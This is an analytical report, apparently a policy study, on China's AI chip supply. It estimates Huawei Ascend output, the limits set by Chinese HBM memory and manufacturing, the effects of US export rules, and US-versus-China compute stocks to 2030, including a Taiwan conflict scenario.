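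A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any customer, because the government thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption covers only this requirement, so Oracle could ship chips to Johor without a country licence but would still need a licence to let ByteDance use more than 760 H100s' worth.

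The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This gap could be large, because recommendation systems are central to the businesses of ByteDance and Alibaba and can run on the same chips as language models. An operator that rents out a whole cluster may struggle to tell which its customer is running.

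How much compute China loses will depend on how many licences US officials grant and whether they change the rule after public comments close on 19 January. If they refuse nearly all applications and enforce the rule, Chinese companies could lose roughly a quarter to a third of the compute they use. China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

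### Do sales keep China dependent?

American policy has alternated between allowing and blocking chip sales to China, partly because officials disagree about how sales affect Huawei. Huang and Lutnick both argued for selling because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys replaces a Huawei Ascend chip. By this argument, Huawei loses revenue and the experience of serving that customer. Developers also keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's own software stays immature and China keeps relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

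In the 2026 market, imported chips add to China's total compute and take few sales from Huawei. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and it can probably sell all of them. Chips were so scarce by late October that mainland dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Imports might take more sales from Huawei in a few years if Chinese memory production catches up.

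The software argument is stronger. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its training run on Ascend chips failed, and the orders for 3 million graphics cards suggest that China's largest internet companies would stay Nvidia customers if they could choose. But Chinese officials have been steering inference to Chinese suppliers while letting in some H200s for training, where Ascend chips are weakest. This protects Huawei's market for the work its chips do best and still gives the labs American chips for training. Sales on those terms relieve China's shortage without making it much more dependent on Nvidia.

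There is also good evidence that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and kept pursuing that goal when Washington offered first the H20 and then the H200. James thinks the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia to win back the market. Still, the controls have a downside for the United States. Companies such as Alibaba had little reason before 2022 to put up with Chinese chips and help improve them, and the controls gave them one.

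Beijing's handling of the H200 gives a rough idea of how much it values independence. Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chips and were paying triple for the few on the open market. Officials still kept out the equivalent of nearly 30% of all the compute in China at the end of 2025, which they would have let in if they cared mainly about quantity.

China loses less by refusing the chips than that comparison implies, because they are already in Hong Kong and Beijing can admit them at any time. Beijing also accepts foreign compute in other forms. Dealers can legally sell smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies have rented abroad on a large scale. Officials have blocked only a legal supply big enough to take orders away from Chinese chipmakers. They seem willing to accept slower growth in compute for a few years to protect that market, provided the leading labs have enough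 to train on. An offer of more H200s would therefore give Washington less leverage in a negotiation than China's shortage suggests.

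## How many AI chips can China make by itself through 2030?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. Only about one in six will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a Chinese factory. The rest will use leftover or smuggled foreign memory, or a slower kind. China can already make processors faster than it can find good memory for them, so until about 2028 its output depends mostly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. After that, the weakness of each chip will limit China's total computing power about as much as the shortage of memory.

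### Number of chips and power per chip

A company's output of compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by their average power. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 work out as:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 H100e ≈ 880,000 H100e

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 H100e ≈ 23 million H100e

Nvidia makes four times as many AI chips as Huawei, and its average chip is almost seven times as fast. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its chips provide only 6% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

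Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, so the number has nearly doubled in a year. Its compute output has grown more slowly because the new Ascend 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C it replaces.

### Making the processor

Chip factories print many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

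The difference comes mainly from lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. TSMC has extreme ultraviolet machines, which can print very fine lines in a single exposure. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one by 2029. Epoch therefore expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030, and thinks China's own advanced lithography machines will probably arrive after that.

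SMIC has plenty of capacity at the chip density it can manage. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that its capacity for 7-nanometre-class and better chips would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these numbers conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth-most of any company in the world, and it has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. SMIC could still import some ASML machines that are good enough for 7-nanometre chips. Chinese firms have also stockpiled tools before new controls took effect, because Japan and the Netherlands often follow American rules months late or not at all.

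How many working chips come out of those wafers depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

share of good dies ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch's example, a defect rate at which 70% of 137 mm² phone processor dies work would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The same formula gives 18% for each of the two 665 mm² dies in an Ascend 910C and 35% for each of the two 400 mm² dies in an Ascend 950. At that defect rate, shrinking the dies would have doubled the working silicon Huawei gets from each wafer, which is probably why it accepted a lower rated speed than the previous chip's.

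At a 35% yield, making 1.5 million chips a year would take Huawei roughly 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², and if 49 of them work, that is enough for 24 two-die chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory.

Packaging limits how powerful each chip can be. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028. The denser process provides only a small part of that increase, so Huawei has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. China is fairly strong in packaging because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged foreign firms' chips for decades. Epoch's model assumes these companies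 can keep up; if they can't, its production figures are upper limits.

### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch reached its estimate of 1.5 million chips by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last column below shows each batch in H100e, based on the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
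|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, plus the effect of HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Half the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. They probably use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. Epoch infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT can supply LPDDR in large quantities, since LPDDR brings in about two-thirds of its main business revenue, according to TrendForce. The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for prefill, the part of inference that needs the least bandwidth.

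The 910C batch relies on the stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, and Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the single month between the announcement and the deadline. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB). Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. The chips Huawei had already made would have used about 122 million GB:

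13 million × 16 GB × 80% ≈ 166 million GB

166 million − 122 million ≈ 45 million GB left

45 million × 80% ÷ 128 GB per chip ≈ 280,000 chips

The other 150,000 come from smuggled HBM. Epoch assumes this HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, which saved part of the stockpile for 2026. It estimated the smuggling from unusual revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung memory, and describes the result as highly speculative. The old Samsung stacks do not fit the 950DT, which needs newer, faster ones.

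That leaves 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, which together have about 0.5% of the compute Nvidia makes in 2026. Epoch projects this figure forward, but it is a narrow measure of what China can make by itself. If CXMT also supplies the 950PR's memory, China can make almost a million of the year's chips without foreign memory. Together they equal about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, though most perform poorly at the stages of inference that need fast memory.

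### Why Chinese HBM is scarce

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts that CXMT will process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to the American firm Micron's total. Almost all of CXMT's wafers go to ordinary memory (DRAM) for phones, computers and servers. At the end of 2025, it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM.

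HBM is much harder to make. The manufacturer has to produce larger, faster memory dies, connect them with vertical wires and stack eight or twelve of them without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that about 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 were good enough to use and that 70% of the stacks then survived assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to expand HBM production, because the Chinese government will press it to.

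CXMT is ahead of schedule on HBM3E, a faster generation of HBM. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT would finish developing it in 2027, but the company has already begun making small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. However, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that only 20–30% of the output was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that in tests the chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

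CXMT is going ahead with production at yields that would normally make a company wait, because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory. Some are paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their chip prices by 20–50%, partly because of the cost of memory. Chinese negotiators also seem to regard HBM as the main problem. In trade talks in 2025, they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

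### From memory wafers to chips in 2028

To project Huawei's output, Epoch starts from the wafers CXMT will use for HBM and works out how many finished chips they can supply:

chips = HBM wafers × good stacks per wafer × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

The wafer numbers come from SemiAnalysis, which expects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch adds 10% for XMC and assumes all of it goes to Huawei.

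These are year-end rates, so CXMT will process far fewer wafers over each year than they suggest. Epoch also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so most wafers that CXMT starts in the second half of a year count towards the next. Together these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. They affect when a country reaches its long-run capacity more than how large that capacity is. If CXMT meets its targets, much of the benefit of its 2028 expansion will appear in 2029.

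In the model, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own chips. Huawei then makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, and Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei.

If China's other chip designers get as much compute from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does, their 35% of CXMT's memory would bring China's total from Chinese HBM to about 1.4 million H100e in 2028. But Nvidia makes only about 60% of the compute added worldwide each year, and other American designers make most of the rest. Counting every designer on both sides therefore makes China's output slightly smaller relative to America's than comparing Huawei with Nvidia suggests.

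### As memory improves, the weakness of each chip matters more

Epoch splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two factors: how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte. For Huawei, Epoch counts only chips with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | Nearly 200× | About 100× |
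| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The third row is the product of the first two. Huawei's memory supply grows almost sevenfold relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028, but the gap in compute only halves because Nvidia's chips have so much more computing power per gigabyte of memory.

Part of that change comes from Nvidia's response to the memory shortage. Early reports put the memory of its Rubin Ultra chip at 1,000 GB, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB, and Epoch assumes 256 GB. Using less memory per chip lets Nvidia make more chips from the same supply. Huawei could do the same, but it would need more logic dies, so SMIC's capacity would start to matter again.

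Extra memory would therefore help Huawei less than its present shortage suggests. Epoch tested this by supposing that Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much is implausible, since the HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per GB.

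The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM provide 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, while the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. China could therefore come closer to the US in serving existing models than in training new ones.

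Huawei has changed its schedule since Epoch's study. In September 2026 it said the training version of its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). A version for prefill will follow in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 is twice as fast as the 950, so in 2027 Nvidia's Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960, compared with 17.5 times as fast as the 950.

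Releasing the Ascend 960 earlier will do little to raise Huawei's total compute output while memory is scarce. Huawei says that a system of 4,096 of these chips will perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second and have 1 million GB of HBM. Each chip is then roughly equal to an H100 and uses about 250 GB of memory. The 950DT, which Epoch expects in 2026, is half as fast but uses only 96 GB. The 960 therefore provides about a quarter less compute per gigabyte, so switching to it early could reduce the total H100e Huawei makes from a fixed supply of HBM. Customers would still benefit from connecting fewer, faster chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also conceded at the September event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

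### An optimistic case for 2030

Memory production could grow quickly after 2028. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its wafer capacity by 2030, and the share it gives to HBM would reach about 30% if it keeps rising on trend. Other Chinese companies are likely to be making HBM by then. China's total DRAM capacity could reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, according to one estimate. For an optimistic case, Epoch raised this to 2 million and assumed that 30% would go to HBM, which is 18 times the HBM capacity at the end of 2026.

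Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Still, Huawei would produce about as much compute in that one year as American companies owned in total at the end of 2025. With 1.4 million wafers instead of 2 million, the range would be about 8–13 million H100e.

More wafers explain only part of the increase from 1 million in 2028. The estimate also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch assumes the 980 will be four times as fast as the 960 and have 384 GB of memory, which would give it about 2.6 times as much compute per gigabyte. If Huawei put more memory in each chip, the total would fall accordingly.

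SMIC might also lack the factory capacity for this case. The 980 would be eight times as fast as the 950 on a process that is perhaps 20% denser, so most of the increase would have to come from more silicon. If 35% of dies worked, as in the earlier example, Huawei would need 67,000–101,000 wafers a month to make 12–18 million H100e. SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027 is 80,000 wafers a month, and it has other customers. Doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers needed, and Huawei's own factories could help. Even so, by 2030 China may need progress in both logic and memory, whereas in 2026 it has spare logic capacity.

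### LogicFolding

For the 2030s, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers could fit nearly twice as many of SMIC's transistors into the same footprint without better lithography. Some signals would also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die, which would save power and let the chip run faster.

The layers need a huge number of tiny connections between them, so the manufacturer directly joins copper pads on the two dies, a technique called hybrid bonding. China has experience with the technique from flash memory, and export controls do not explicitly cover much of the equipment. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of the machines, got about 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year.

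Huawei is starting with phones because their dies are small and run cool. If 70% of phone dies work, a stack of two works 49% of the time, even with perfect bonding. Only 12% of 800 mm² dies work, so a stack of two would work about 1.4% of the time. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before joining them, but it would still throw away about seven out of every eight large dies. Heat is also a bigger problem for Ascend chips, which use hundreds of watts, than for phone chips, which use about 10.

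Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area and can either use 41% less power or reach a 13% higher top speed. By October, Huawei was testing the 2027 version, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. Three more generations of phone chips are to follow before LogicFolding reaches an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, which will probably take more than two layers.

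Nvidia is likely to stack logic first. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly use two layers on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's unstacked Ascend chips that year will have about 137 million. LogicFolding should still help with the problem Huawei will have by then, since it adds compute without adding memory. But every folded chip needs at least two layers of working silicon, so folding also increases demand on SMIC.

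### How the 2025 forecasts have held up

Two forecasts from late 2025 said that Huawei would stay far behind, and both underestimated how many chips it would make.

Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT's HBM would be enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch now estimates 240,000, so they were nearly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about the total number of chips. They expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026, and fewer than in 2025, unless it got more foreign HBM. Without any smuggled HBM, Epoch's estimate would still be about 1.27 million. Part of the Samsung stockpile lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei built half its chips around slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

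SemiAnalysis has also raised its forecast for CXMT. In 2025 it expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but by June 2026 it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, projects Huawei's chip production in a median case and a deliberately aggressive one. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles each number. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 matches the aggressive case, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the two.

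McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He said SemiAnalysis had estimated 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the closest figure in its September forecast is 250,000–300,000 for 2026, which covered only chips with CXMT's memory.

His main conclusion has held up better than his chip counts. In his aggressive case, Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and Epoch's figure for 2026 is just under 4%. Huawei's chips are so much weaker than Nvidia's that an error of half a million chips hardly changes the comparison.

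These comparisons are between estimates, since Huawei does not publish its production and Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for its wafer numbers. Huawei's own statements give a partial check. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, which contain at least 384,000 chips if each has the standard 384. That fits Epoch's estimate of about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it makes the US Commerce Department's claim that China would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025 look too low. 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026) reports that Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend now has a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's sales would help explain that lead even if Huawei's output were modest.

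### What could make the projections wrong

CXMT may be giving more of its capacity to HBM than the model assumes. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing a Korean newspaper, put the share at about 20% of DRAM output. Wang and colleagues expect the share to be less than 9% at the end of 2026 and to reach 20% only at the end of 2028. If the newspaper is right, and CXMT can turn those wafers into working stacks, Chinese HBM production could be about two years ahead of the forecast. However, this second-hand report is weaker evidence than CXMT's own filings, which showed almost no revenue from HBM in 2025.

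Better yields would have a similar effect. CXMT would get nearly three times as much HBM from each wafer if it matched SK Hynix's 70% yield. Epoch's model already assumes some improvement by 2028, so the gain over its forecast would be smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Chinese companies are also developing their own HBM assembly equipment, which would make their progress less dependent on imported tools. But the United States and its allies could slow CXMT by restricting those tools more tightly.

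A larger omission from Epoch's 1% figure for 2028 is chips that don't need HBM. Epoch leaves them out because the later chips in Huawei's published plans all use faster memory. But Huawei can change its plans quickly, as it did with the 950PR. By the earlier yield calculation, every 10,000 wafers a month at SMIC could supply almost 3 million 950PRs a year. That is 1.5 million H100e, more than Epoch expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei would have to outbid phone and server makers for ordinary memory, which is also scarce. The chips would be slow at producing text. New model designs that need less memory bandwidth could make them more useful, but would make Nvidia's chips more useful too.

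If China built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine before 2030, it would be the biggest surprise for chip performance, but it would have little immediate effect on output. SMIC would have to install the machines, develop a new process and raise its yields before it could use them to make Ascend chips in quantity. CXMT's next generation of memory does not strictly need such machines, since Micron made comparable memory without them.

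## What will the balance look like in 2030?

On current production forecasts, American companies will own between 7 and 37 times as much AI compute at the end of 2030 as there is in China, compared with about 7 times as much at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many foreign chips will reach China or how fast American supply will grow after 2028. China's stock grows more than sixfold in every case. Few forecasters have estimated both countries' compute so far ahead. The Federal Reserve, for example, left China out of its chart of planned clusters to 2030 because it had too little information about Chinese projects.

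### From yearly supply to a stock

The calculation adds up each country's stock year by year:

stock at year's end = stock a year earlier − chips retired + chips added

The starting points are 15 million H100e for American companies and 2.1 million for chips inside China. Rented chips count for their owners.

*Retired chips.* According to IFP, earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. Owners can then move them to lighter work, so the calculation assumes that every chip is retired after five years. Chips that either country owned at the end of 2025 are therefore excluded from the totals for the end of 2030. This removes only 15 million H100e from an American stock of several hundred million. The dispute over how much compute smugglers had brought in by 2025 also has no effect on the 2030 totals.

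*American supply.* Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 and just under 100 million in 2028. Epoch AI based this on the supply of HBM, assuming that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's output in 2026 and 44% in 2028. Other American designers add about half as much again. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, while Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 1.42 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. American companies buy about three-quarters of all these chips, so

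American additions ≈ Nvidia's output × 1.5 × 0.75

The calculation assumes that buyers' spending stays flat in 2029 and 2030. Supply still grows by 30% a year, because chips' compute per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

*Chinese supply.* Using only Chinese memory, Huawei and its domestic rivals make about 0.5 million H100e in 2026 and 1.8 million in 2028. Each total includes 380,000 H100e of Huawei chips with slower memory, assuming Huawei keeps making them at the 2026 rate. Output then doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could triple its HBM capacity between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, and modestly better chips would turn that into a fourfold increase in output.

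*Foreign chips.* Smugglers diverted roughly 4% of American designers' output to China in 2025. The second case assumes that smuggling and licensed imports together stay at 4%. It also adds 0.4 million H100e in 2026 for Huawei chips that use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

The third case is the best for China. It takes the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei in 2030, 18 million H100e, and adds 50% for other Chinese designers, for a total of 27 million. It assumes that American output stays at its 2028 level and that China still receives foreign chips equal to 4% of that output.

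In this table of yearly additions, an asterisk marks an interpolation, an extrapolation or an assumption.

| Million H100e added | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 26 | 54* | 110 | 143* | 186* |
| American companies, output frozen | 26 | 54* | 110 | 110* | 110* |
| Chinese chips with Chinese memory | 0.5 | 0.9* | 1.8 | 3.6* | 7.2* |
| The same, best case | 0.5 | 0.9* | 1.8 | 7.0* | 27* |
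| Foreign chips reaching China | 1.4* | 2.9* | 5.9* | 7.6* | 9.9* |
| The same, output frozen | 1.4* | 2.9* | 5.9* | 5.9* | 5.9* |

The stocks that result, in millions of H100e, are:

| End of year | US | China, own memory only | China, with foreign chips | US, output frozen | China, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 41 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 41 | 4.4 |
| 2027 | 95 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 95 | 8.2 |
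| 2028 | 205 | 5.3 | 16 | 205 | 16 |
| 2029 | 340 | 8.2 | 26 | 310 | 28 |
| 2030 | 520 | 14 | 42 | 410 | 60 |

The American numbers for the next two years could be too high. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's new Rubin chips in its 2026 estimate but notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. The least certain Chinese number is the 4% for foreign chips. Each extra percentage point would add about 7 million H100e to the Chinese stock by 2030, half as much compute as China makes with its own memory over the whole period.

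### Ratio, absolute stock and lag

| | US stock ÷ Chinese stock | China's share of world stock | Chinese stock | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | 10% | 2.1 million H100e | Under 2 years |
| End of 2030, own memory only | 37 | 2% | 14 million H100e | 5 years |
| End of 2030, with foreign chips | 12 | 6% | 42 million H100e | 4 years |
| End of 2030, best case | 7 | 10% | 60 million H100e | 3½ years |

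The lag is the time since American companies had as much compute as China has now. They passed China's current 2.1 million H100e around the spring of 2024, if their stock grew at the same rate as the world's.

If China can use only memory it makes itself, it falls much further behind, but its stock of compute still grows almost sevenfold. Its independence increases even more. In 2025 even Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so foreign governments could have cut off the supply of nearly all of China's compute. By 2030 China would have 14 million H100e made with Chinese memory, close to the total that American companies owned at the end of 2025.

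China's stock in 2030 would be a great deal of compute for any purpose that needs a fixed amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and customers. China's stock would nominally be eight times as large, though many companies would share it and some would be wasted because of Huawei's software.

The ratio and the lag can also move apart. In the best case for China the ratio returns to seven, but the lag is twice as long as in 2025. The reason is that American growth slows:

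lag in years ≈ log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth of the American stock)

A sevenfold gap in compute equals 1.6 years of American growth if the American stock grows 3.3-fold a year, but more than three and a half years if it grows 1.7-fold a year. A slowdown in American investment could therefore shrink the ratio while China stayed just as many years behind.

The stock of compute also changes more slowly than the supply of new chips. In the best case, American companies add only 3.3 times as much compute as China during 2030. If both countries kept adding chips at those rates, the ratio of their stocks would fall gradually from 7 towards 3.3 as older chips were retired. With only Chinese memory, the ratio peaks at about 42 in 2029 and has started to fall by the end of 2030.

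Epoch AI estimates that individual Chinese chips will remain three to four years behind Western ones until at least 2030. In 2025 there were signs that this lag might shrink. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by July 2025. Chinese memory bandwidth was growing by 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere. Blablová and Rahman thought Chinese chips might draw level in the next generation, but they still expected manufacturing and software problems to leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

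Blablová and Rahman's conclusion has held up, but the trend they described has reversed. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, though part of the change since they wrote comes from measuring at 4-bit rather than 16-bit precision. Nvidia led Huawei in memory bandwidth by 8 terabytes a second to 3.2 at the time, and now leads by 22 to 4. They had warned that controls on HBM might disrupt the trend, and the controls did.

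### Other forecasts

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the market research firm IDC expects China's AI computing capacity to grow from 1,037 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. At 16-bit precision, that is growth from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. This 2.7-fold growth over three years is close to that in the case with only Chinese memory, where the stock grows 2.5 times to 5.3 million. IDC's total is lower because it starts from the official count, which may omit smuggled chips. An official speech gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, and if that is right, IDC's starting figure is about a third too low.

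Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the world's AI data centre capacity will grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. China's share would rise from 11% to 15%, and the American share would be a little under 70%, giving the US less than five times China's capacity.

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring in gigawatts. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so in 2026 China's share was 11.5% by power but about 5% by H100e, excluding smuggled chips. If the same correction applied in 2031, 15% of the power would be 6.5% of the compute, close to the 6% in the case with foreign chips. The share would be lower still if Nvidia's efficiency kept improving faster than Huawei's. Europe 2031 also assumes the rise to 15%, based on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*,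 rather than deriving it from chip production. In April 2025 that group forecast 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, but a draft of the *Compute Forecast* gives its newer figure as 300.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, cites a study in which America has about 11 times China's compute if Washington closes the remaining gaps in those controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and has an interest in the policy, but the figure falls between the ratios of 9 and 16 that the first two cases above give for the end of 2026. If controls kept foreign chips out of China until 2030, the ratio would be far higher than 11.

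### Taiwan and imports

No one has set a numerical threshold for parity. Even if a two-to-one American lead counted, which is a generous standard, China would need 260 million H100e in 2030 to match the projected American stock at that ratio. That is over four times China's best case, so parity would also require the United States to fall far short of its projection or China to far exceed its own.

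A war over Taiwan would shrink the American lead fastest. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and a larger share of AI chips, since nearly all American designers rely on TSMC. If a war cut American companies off from new chips at the end of 2026, while China went on making its own and both countries kept their old chips running, the United States would have 41 million H100e by 2030 and China 18 million, a ratio of 2.3 to one. If the war came at the end of 2028 instead, the ratio would be almost eight to one, because American companies would have had two more years of deliveries.

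The loss would also have to be nearly total. If factories elsewhere could supply even a tenth of the chips American companies were expecting, the ratio after a war in 2026 would be five to one. China's factories might also stop running. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less, since production would be hard to stop without bombing the plants, but the plants use foreign equipment and materials that a blockade could cut off. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's, though this covers every industry that uses chips and does not measure how many Ascends Huawei could still make.

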